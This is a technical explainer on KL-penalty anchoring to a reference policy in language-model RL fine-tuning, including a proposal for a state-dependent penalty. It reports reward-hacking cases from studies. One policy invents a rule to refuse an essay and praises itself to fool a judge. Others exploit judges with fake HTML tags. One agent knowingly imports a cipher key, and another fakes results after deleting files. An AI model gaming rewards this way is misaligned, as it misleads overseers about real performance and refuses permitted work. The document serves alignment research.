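# State-dependent anchoring to a reference policy during fine-tuning

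## What a reference policy and a KL penalty do

When developers fine-tune an AI model with reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from an earlier version of itself. They usually give this penalty the same strength in every context. State-dependent anchoring is a proposal to make it stronger in risky contexts and weaker in others.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

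A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, which teaches it to continue documents. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to assign those responses a higher probability, token by token. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes SFT examples ranging from role-play and translation to mathematics and coding with tools.

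Reinforcement learning usually starts from the SFT model. The model now writes its own responses, often many to the same prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward. The update makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, the reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model to predict which response people prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running unit tests on code. Both scores are imperfect measures of what the developers want. A reward model can rate a confident wrong answer highly, and code can pass its tests without doing its job.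 The score used in training is therefore called a proxy reward, and what it is meant to measure is called the true reward.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. For a language model, the action is the next token, and the state is the prompt and the tokens written so far. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (Moonshot AI, 2026) defines the policy this way, as the probability of token i given the prompt x and the prefix up to i. When the model works as an agent, the state also includes whatever its tools have returned, such as search results or error messages. It is equally valid to treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action. The two descriptions are consistent because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

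### The objective

With a penalty for drift, training tries to find the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that π writes to it, r(x, y) is the proxy reward, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The reference policy π_ref is most often a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The penalty weight β sets the exchange rate between reward and drift. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of

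log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

over responses that π itself writes. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

The KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model is simple to measure. The usual method, described in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to sample a response from the model in training, run both models over it to get the log-probability each assigns to every token, add these up for each model, and subtract one sum from the other. If the two models assign identical probabilities, the result is zero.

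The KL penalty is usefully asymmetric. It is large when the policy writes things the reference would hardly ever write, but small when the policy only stops writing some of the things the reference would. For example, the penalty is log 100, or 4.6 nats, if the policy always chooses an action to which the reference gave 1% probability, but only 0.7 nats if it always chooses the same one of two actions that the reference gave 50% each.

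The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the penalty is also a sum, with one term for each state the model passes through. The same β multiplies every term, so the penalty per nat of drift is the same for a token in a poem as for a token in a command that deletes files. Nearly all of the standard theory assumes a uniform penalty like this.

### What the optimum looks like

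The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and divide the objective by −β, so that the task becomes to minimize the average of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β

Now define Z(x) as the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing each term of that sum by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting π* into the quantity to minimize gives KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, the optimum is π*. Training with this penalty amounts to multiplying the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescaling.

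A two-action example shows the effect of β. Suppose the reference policy gives 1% probability to an action with proxy reward 1 and 99% to an action with proxy reward 0. The optimal policy multiplies the rewarded action's reference odds, 1 to 99, by exp(1/β). At β = 1 the factor is 2.7, and the action's probability rises from 1% to 2.7%. At β = 0.2 the factor is 148, and the probability rises to 60%.

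At β = 0.2, the optimal policy has an average reward of 0.60 and a KL divergence of 2.09 nats from the reference. The penalty is therefore 0.42, and the objective is 0.18. The reference policy itself would score 0.01. A policy that always took the rewarded action would get the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.92, for an objective of 0.08. The optimal policy takes the rewarded action only 60% of the time because going further would increase the penalty more than the reward.

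Under this formula, an action to which the reference policy gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, so the reference determines which actions are possible. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, and multiplying all rewards and β by ten leaves the optimum unchanged. A β of 0.05 in one laboratory's code may therefore keep the policy closer to the reference than a β of 0.1 in another's.

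### Why developers anchor

One reason is that the reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data. Developers train it on comparisons between responses from the SFT model or something close to it. On very different text its scores are extrapolations, and optimization favors responses whose extrapolated scores are too high. Keeping π near π_ref keeps the responses similar to those on which the scores are reliable.

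The penalty also helps keep the model's output fluent, because the reference policy produces ordinary language and a model kept close to it mostly does too. Without a penalty, the best policy for a prompt puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, however strange. Lambert writes that in practice, over-optimized models produce nonsensical or repeated text, suddenly switch languages, and give mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

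A reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure whether the model still translates well or still refuses to help someone make a poison. The reference policy has those behaviours from earlier training, and the penalty may be the only term in the objective that protects them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, whose 2026 work Lambert summarizes, found some evidence that drift is linked to such losses. They compared models fine-tuned in several ways, and the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model predicted how much skill the model lost on old tasks, with an R² of 0.96. They measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task, and in the opposite direction from the penalty, averaging over the original model's outputs. The result is encouraging for a penalty that is also computed only on training prompts, though a correlation across training methods is weaker evidence than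 an experiment that varies β.

Besides anchoring, another way to keep old skills is to add an auxiliary loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples to the reinforcement learning objective. Moonshot AI did this to prevent forgetting in Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5 (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025).

### Reward hacking, relative to a reference

When training on a bad proxy raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls or stays behind, the result is usually called reward hacking. A precise definition needs a standard for what counts as a proxy. Training a model on the exact negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but nobody would mistake that for a proxy. The definition also needs a level of true reward below which the result counts as reward hacking, since a model that ends up mediocre after training has not obviously hacked anything.

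Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, take both from the reference policy, which they call the base policy. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does:

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

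where J(π, R) is the average true reward R that π collects over time. If an optimal policy for the proxy satisfies this inequality, the proxy is hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same test, with the base policy written as π_ref.

Their traffic example shows both halves of the definition. A few self-driving cars help to regulate a motorway full of human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The proxy is sensible when the base policy is normal driving, because faster traffic then means shorter commutes. But a policy trained hard on average speed learns to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, but the cars on the ramp never arrive, and total commute time is far longer than with human drivers. Human drivers almost never park indefinitely on a ramp, so this behaviour had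 no effect on the correlation that made the proxy look good.

In an invented case with three possible answers, lowering β while keeping the same proxy and reference is enough to turn a gain in true reward into a large loss. The reference gives 50% probability to a useless answer (proxy reward 0, true reward 0), 49.9% to a good one (1 and 1), and 0.1% to a fake (3 and −5). Under the reference, proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.88, and the average true reward is 0.49. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the fake about 1% of the time, and the average true reward rises to 0.67. At β = 0.2, it produces the fake 98% of the time, and the average true reward falls to −4.9.

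Under this definition, a policy that never leaves the reference cannot hack, because it earns exactly the reference's true reward. A large enough β therefore rules out reward hacking in this sense, but the policy then learns nothing. The definition is also lenient, because a policy that fakes a tenth of its answers does not count as hacking if it still beats the reference overall. For a developer who worries about a few dangerous contexts, an average over all contexts may be the wrong thing to compare.

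### Who still uses the penalty in 2026

Lambert calls a KL penalty to a reference policy the most popular form of regularization and says most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026. But several prominent teams have dropped it when training with verifiable rewards, especially when training agents.

The GLM-5 team removed the KL term from the algorithm for its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. *Kimi K3* (2026) presents a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that trails only the strongest proprietary models. Lambert also reports that in TMax, a recipe he co-authored for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but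 lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0. By contrast, the public training code open-instruct has a fixed β of 0.05.

Moonshot AI's models have no penalty toward a fixed reference, but they do have an anchor that moves along with them. The objective in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* contains the term τ·log(π/π_old), where π_old is the policy that wrote the current batch of responses. The loss on a response is zero when its log-ratio equals the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, divided by τ. This is the same exponential tilt as in the formula for π*, with π_old in place of π_ref. The successor, K2.5, has a squared log-ratio penalty to π_old. A moving anchor limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it ends up from where it started. In the example with 1% and 99%, if τ = 1 and each round reaches its optimum exactly, the probability of the rewarded action rises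 to 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. A fixed reference with β = 1 would have held it at 2.7% however many rounds were run.

There is a reasonable case for dropping the fixed reference. Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models, so the penalty is less necessary. He adds that reinforcement learning stays fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own outputs. He cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate streets by compass directions and then had to follow "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. When training fails in long agent runs, the cause is often a mismatch between the model being updated and the slightly different copy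 that generates the text, which a penalty toward an old checkpoint doesn't fix.

But the first argument applies to only some of the tasks these teams train on. Moonshot AI also trains on open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer, so it has a model judge the answers against written rubrics. For K2.5, it used several alternative rubrics to reduce reward hacking. The GLM-5 team combines rules, reward models and model-written evaluations, and identifies reward models as the most open to exploitation. Reward design now does part of the job that a KL penalty used to do.

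Part of it has also moved to a later stage. GLM-5 goes through several rounds of reinforcement learning with different goals, and its developers found that earlier skills degraded along the way, which they attribute to the sequence of rounds rather than the missing penalty. To fix this, they added a final distillation stage in which the model learns to match its own earlier checkpoints. The training signal is log(π_teacher/π) on the model's own outputs, and its average is exactly minus the KL divergence to the teacher. The teacher depends on which stage's training set the prompt came from. *Motif 3* (2026) has a comparable stage with seven specialist teachers, one per domain, and uses neither the environment reward nor the reference penalty in that stage. In both recipes, the developers already use context to choose which model the trained model should stay close to.

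Developers have not yet agreed on how close a fine-tuned policy should stay to its reference policy. They can use one KL penalty coefficient β for every state, remove the penalty, or replace β with a function β(s) that rises where a mistake is likely or serious. The question is whether β(s) achieves more true reward than the best single β for the same amount of reward hacking and forgetting.

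## Reward hacking under weak and strong KL penalties

Experiments that vary a single β only partly support the expectation that a weak KL penalty lets the policy hack its reward, while a strong one prevents this but lowers performance. In some experiments, β had little effect except on when the policy stopped moving. In others, a penalty prevented a collapse that occurred without it, or simply made the model worse.

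These experiments need a measure of true reward, but human ratings are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint. Researchers therefore usually replace human raters with a strong evaluator, called the gold reward model. They train a weaker proxy reward model on data labeled by the gold model, train the policy against the proxy alone, and then score the resulting policy with the gold model.

### One curve for every β

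Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. Their policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters. They optimized against the proxies using either proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that discourages large changes in a single update, or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and selects the one with the highest proxy score, without training the policy.

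Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the reinforcement learning runs fit

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where R is the gain in gold score and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and is back to zero at log d = a/b. The second d is larger by a factor of e, so its KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large. By this law, a policy that drifts 7.4 times as far as the best one has lost everything it gained.

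Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In one set, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β. A penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the value of β. They call this effect "akin to early stopping". A developer could have reached the same gold score by training without a penalty and keeping an earlier checkpoint.

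At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. This is probably because the penalty favors policies that gain more proxy reward per nat of divergence, including reward that comes from the proxy's errors.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how β could act as a stopping time. For a given proxy and reference, the optimal policy π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z depends only on β, so varying β traces a single path that starts at the reference. A learner with no penalty follows the same path if it multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηr) at every step and rescales. After t steps it reaches π_ref · exp(ηt·r)/Z, which is the optimum for β = 1/(ηt), so stopping earlier is equivalent to using a larger β. Neural networks follow this path only roughly, so whether the equivalence holds in practice must be determined by experiment.

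Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, most of which they left at default values. Even in their runs with β = 0, PPO kept each update near a recent policy, which slowed the drift from the starting point. This indirect constraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

### The same hump without a reward model

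Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on pairs of responses that people have ranked. Its loss comes from solving the formula for the optimum for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Z term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, so the difference in reward is β times the difference in log-ratios. Training increases this difference in favor of the preferred response. Here β is part of the loss instead of multiplying a separate penalty, but a smaller β still lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

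Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used seven values of β with each of three losses (DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC). GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao's formula fit them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence (a quadratic in d did about as well). Many of the loosely constrained runs performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

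The curve of win rate against KL divergence differed between runs, however. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference policy and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. Correcting for response length shifted the curve, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a response predicted its log-ratio between policy and reference. At every model size, length was a better predictor when the KL budget was tight. They suggest that a model that can't move far from the reference relies more on simple features such as length. If so, a strong uniform penalty can leave the simplest exploits in place while blocking more useful changes.

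### A sweep against a language-model judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao's design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3-14B to predict these scores without written reasoning. The trained judge's scores closely matched the gold judge's on a fixed test set (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then used the trained judge to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

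Every policy showed similar reward hacking, so none of the penalties in the sweep prevented it, though a large enough β must still work.

The penalties tested may also have been weaker than they look. Liu and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, σ. Dividing the reward by σ has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by σ. When σ is about 0.2 points, a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.02 on the judge's own scale. So with this normalization, a "uniform" penalty already varies from prompt to prompt, but it varies with the spread of the judge's scores rather than with risk, and it is weakest where the judge gives the responses nearly equal scores.

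The same experiments showed that a rising gold score can itself be a product of hacking. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the policy's gold score kept rising, but Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policy had learned to trick the judge. Asked for an essay on habits, it refused, made up a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave this response a 9. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as judge. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have prevented the trick.

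### Evidence that the penalty does more than stop training

If a KL penalty is only a form of early stopping, it should add nothing to a run that already stops at a good moment. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that nearly tests this. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and used GPT-4.1-nano both to provide preferences and as the final judge. They stopped every run early based on its win rate during training and tuned the strength of each method, searching β between 0.03 and 0.15 for the ordinary penalty. The table gives win rates against reference responses, in percent.

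| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The KL penalty beat early stopping alone at all three model sizes. This is evidence against treating Gao's result as a general rule, but it is noisy. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline at 1.5B, the penalized model's win rate was 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, a wider spread than most of the gaps in the table.

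Reference resets replace the reference policy with the current policy every 200 steps. In theory, this should have the same effect as a smaller β. The rounds add up as they do with Moonshot AI's moving anchor, so k rounds at β end at the same optimum as one long run at β/k. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 should match a fixed reference at β = 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, with Pythia 1B as the policy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. Proxy scores were roughly the same with and without resetting the reference policy, but resets raised the gold win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. No fixed β from 0.03 to 0.08 matched the gold scores achieved with resets. Lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference helped, but less than resets. Resets also clearly raised the win rate for Pythia 2.8B (from 68.5% to 76.4%) and Qwen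 2.5 0.5B (from 54.1% to 70.2%), but made no real difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B (82.0% with resets, 82.5% without).

Two policies can have about the same proxy reward, and in theory the same optimum, but differ greatly in true reward. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this is because hacked responses tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the reward. In their runs, the gradient became small only after the reward had levelled off, and the proxy's error on the policy's own responses fell along with the gradient. Resets give training time to reach these flatter regions before it moves on.

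Ackermann and colleagues then dropped the reference policy and penalized the squared length of the gradient. The method computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows which way to move the parameters to make the gradient smaller. This gave the best results in the table. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which text doesn't have. The researchers also acknowledge that a proxy with a broad, flat region of error could defeat the method.

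The curve of true reward against KL divergence can shift, which is encouraging for state-dependent anchoring. But these methods shifted it without a state-dependent penalty β(s), so a varying penalty has to beat both these methods and a fixed β.

### Rewards from a program

Ackermann and colleagues also trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. In one, a program checked the answer. In the other, a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, was given the correct answer and graded the response. They set the KL penalty's β to 0.05 without tuning it. The table gives accuracy on test problems, in percent.

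| Method | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When the program supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the 1.5B model. When the judge supplied it, training without the penalty ruined the 1.5B model, while training with the penalty produced a useful one. Unpenalized policies learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. Stopping earlier would have closed some of the gap between penalized and unpenalized models, since accuracy in the unpenalized 0.5B run peaked early and then fell. The 1.9% figure therefore overstates the benefit of the penalty alone.

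Still, the same β on the same problems helped under one reward and hurt under the other. Developers often train one model on both kinds of task, so a single β is a compromise between them.

Reward hacking can also occur when a program computes the reward. In the GSM8K runs, correctness earned up to 2 points and formatting up to 3, and the 0.5B model trained without a KL penalty focused too much on formatting. With the penalty, accuracy was even lower. On MATH, a harder set of problems, training without the penalty past step 250 raised accuracy on the easiest fifth of the problems from 87.0% to 87.9% and lowered it on the hardest fifth from 15.2% to 14.3%. Ackermann and colleagues also call this reward hacking, but uneven learning seems a better name because the rewarded answers are correct.

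Agents that work in a computer terminal pose a different problem, because their training often collapses. Lambert reported that a small KL penalty softened collapses but lowered the reward with the recipe described in *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists β = 0 and has no run with a penalty, so it doesn't measure that trade-off. It does suggest that many collapses had little to do with distance from a reference. Runs often failed after 300 steps, and reducing noise from the computing infrastructure could be enough to let them continue smoothly to 1,000.

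A KL penalty can stabilize training even when there is no earlier model to preserve. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used GRPO to train models from scratch with a reward given only at the end of a task. Without a penalty (β = 0), the error grew during training. A penalty with β = 0.04 toward the policy that had generated the current batch prevented this. The result provides little evidence about reward hacking, since it concerns stability.

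Ivison and colleagues dealt with hacking mainly by repairing the reward. They used a language model to check their 14,601 automatically generated tasks, and it flagged 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% as leaking the answer. After repairs, the trained 9-billion-parameter model solved 65.6% of one benchmark instead of 59.8%.

A light check of that model's benchmark runs still found two clear hacks. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but imported the secret key from the cipher's code. The agent called this cheating in its reasoning but submitted the solution anyway. In the other, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, so the benchmark's tests were strong enough to catch them.

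### What holds the policy back when β is zero

Even with β set to zero, reinforcement learning itself is one of the things that keep a policy near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL term. The model improved at the new tasks and kept nearly all of its performance on old ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning to the same new-task performance caused substantial forgetting. In further comparisons, they traced the difference to training on the model's own outputs, which led to smaller KL shifts whether or not the method also lowered the probability of wrong answers.

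The R² of 0.96 between KL divergence and forgetting comes from a small image classifier trained to tell even digits from odd ones. In the language-model runs, the same kind of fit gave 0.71. Measuring KL divergence in the direction used by the usual penalty gave an only slightly lower R² in the classifier, 0.93. These figures all concern forgetting, and a policy can hack its reward without forgetting anything.

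Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under idealized conditions, that policy-gradient training with a 0-or-1 reward ends at the fully successful policy closest to the starting one. Without restrictions on the policy, this closest policy keeps the successful responses in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is −log p, where p is the original success rate. For a problem the model already solves 10% of the time, that is 2.3 nats. Once every response succeeds, all rewards are equal and nothing pushes the policy further. Training with a reward model has no such stopping point, because some other response nearly always scores a little higher. This helps explain why developers can drop the penalty more safely when a program computes the reward.

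The successful policy closest to the starting model can still cheat. Suppose that on some problem the starting model passes the tests honestly 10% of the time and by a trick 0.1% of the time. If training preserves the ratio between the two, the final policy uses the trick about 1% of the time. On a problem that the starting model can pass only by the trick, again 0.1% of the time, the closest successful policy uses the trick every time, at a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the starting model.

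Such cases may not be rare. In the Tmax runs, roughly 40% of the sampled prompts produced no successful response in a group of 32, and the training code discarded them. A trick that appears in 0.1% of responses would turn up in about 3% of such groups. It would then be the only response with an above-average reward, and the update would push the policy toward it. Neither on-policy training nor a 0-or-1 reward prevents this.

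Clipping also slows the policy's drift. PPO and GRPO remove the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a set multiple, for example 1.3, of its value under the policy that generated the batch. Tmax has a related rule that ignores tokens on which the policy in training and the copy that generated the text differ too much. Like a moving anchor, these limits do not cap the total drift.

Short runs also limit reward hacking. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps. With reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply as the policies learned their adversarial strategy. A run of 500 steps, the standard length in Tmax, would have ended before that sharp rise. If a short run with β = 0 shows no hacking, that is therefore weak evidence that a longer run would show none.

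### What a varying penalty would have to change

If true reward depended only on the total KL divergence, no choice of β(s) could do better than stopping training at the right time. A varying penalty can help only if some changes from the reference policy raise true reward more than others for the same KL divergence, and if β(s) favors those changes.

Gao and colleagues found evidence for the first condition. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve the gold score and to degrade it, so the two methods could have different gold scores at the same KL divergence. They point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

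An invented example shows how much the second condition could matter. Half of the prompts are safe and half are risky. On every prompt, the reference policy gives the first of two responses with probability 10% and the second with probability 90%. The first response has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1 on safe prompts and −1 on risky ones. The second has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0 on all prompts. A uniform penalty lets the policy change equally on both halves, so the gains and losses cancel and the average true reward is zero for every β. At β = 0.5, the probability of the first response rises to 45% on every prompt, with an average KL divergence of 0.41 nats.

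Holding the policy at the reference on risky prompts and lowering β to 0.37 on safe ones keeps the average KL divergence at 0.41 nats, but the favoured response now reaches 62% on safe prompts and stays at 10% on risky ones. The average true reward rises to 0.26. No uniform β or stopping time could produce this result, because both change the policy on safe and risky prompts together.

The example assumes that the developer knows which prompts are risky. If the risk signal is poor, β(s) would allow the same 0.41 nats of divergence on the wrong prompts and could do worse than a uniform penalty. A convincing experiment would therefore compare β(s) with a tuned single β at equal average KL divergence, and with the best early checkpoint of an unpenalized run. Without those comparisons, a varying penalty that only slows training could be mistaken for one that prevents hacking.

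## Why equal KL distances can carry unequal risk

The KL divergence measures how surprising a policy's behaviour would be to an observer who expected the reference policy. Its formula has no term for harm, so two changes of the same size in nats can have very different consequences.

Suppose that in one state the reference policy deletes a customer's database with a probability of one in a billion. Training raises this to 1% and leaves the proportions of the other actions as they were. The KL divergence in that state is

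0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 ≈ 0.15 nats

A policy that used to choose evenly between two synonyms and now picks one 77% of the time has also drifted by 0.15 nats.

The log-ratio for the deletion is large, 16.1 nats, but the KL divergence multiplies it by the deletion's probability, which is only 1%. Raising an act from probability q to a small probability p adds about p · log(p/q) − p to the divergence, which therefore grows only logarithmically as q shrinks. If the reference gave the deletion a probability of one in a billion billion, raising it to 1% would still add only 0.36 nats.

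An ordinary β doesn't prevent this. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 higher for the deletion than for anything else, perhaps because an empty database passes every test. By the formula for the optimum, a β of 0.05 raises the probability of the deletion from one in a billion to 33%. Keeping it to 1% requires a β of 0.062, and keeping it to one in a million requires 0.145.

### Large proxy gains for almost no KL

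In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the error has a heavy tail, the gain in proxy reward for a given KL divergence can be unlimited. A heavy tail means that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t. Since each of these responses scores at least t, together they add about c or more to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence from the reference is at most about (c/t) · log(1/q), where q is the reference's probability of scoring above t. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t. As t increases, the KL divergence therefore goes to zero while the added reward stays at about c or more, and c can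 be any number.

For example, suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³. With t = 1,000 and c = 10, the policy raises the probability of a set of responses from one in a billion to 1%, as in the database example. This raises the average proxy reward by 15 and requires a KL distance of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000 and the same c, the same gain requires 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability e⁻ᵗ, each of these two changes would require about 10 nats and raise the average by about 10.

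The true reward doesn't increase in the same way. If it has a light tail, its average must return to the reference policy's level as the KL divergence goes to zero. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization doesn't improve the average true reward, which need not fall. But by the same construction, if the possible losses of true reward are heavy-tailed, a policy at a tiny KL divergence can lose an arbitrarily large amount. This case is more worrying for a developer concerned about rare disasters.

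The theorem depends on the heavy tail, and the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B, don't seem to have one. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which implies a light tail. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also ran an adversarial search for text with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the reference policy. They note that the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and that future reward models may differ.

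The theorem also doesn't apply when the reward is bounded, as many rewards are. For example, a program that marks answers right or wrong gives only 0 or 1. GRPO's normalization has a similar effect, since no response in a group of 16 can have a normalized reward above 4. But a bound on the reward rules out only unlimited gains, and the database example requires a proxy advantage of just 1.

Training must also sample a bad response before it can reinforce it. A run that generates a million responses has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of sampling a particular one-in-a-billion response. This is real protection, but the policy can still learn the response gradually if milder versions of it earn reward.

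Optimizing a proxy reward can fail even when its error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, lowering β toward zero raises the true reward without limit. But in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, which used gold reward models to stand in for true reward, the gold reward rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and true reward depend on each other. They give a case in which the proxy's error averages zero at every level of quality and is nonzero only for middling responses. Hard selection on the proxy then picks middling responses whose errors happen to raise their scores, and average quality falls back to where it started. Which responses have errors can therefore matter as much as how large the errors get.

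### Penalizing rare behaviour more steeply

The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues derive from their definition of reward hacking uses a different distance, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It is the average, over the trained policy's own behaviour, of

μ_π / μ_ref − 1

where μ is a policy's occupancy measure, the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, and χ² averages the ratio itself. For the change in synonyms, χ² is 0.29. For the database deletion, it is 100,000.

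The guarantee is a lower bound on the true reward. If the proxy has correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference. To prove it, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract r times the standardized true reward from the standardized proxy. What remains has variance 1 − r² under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

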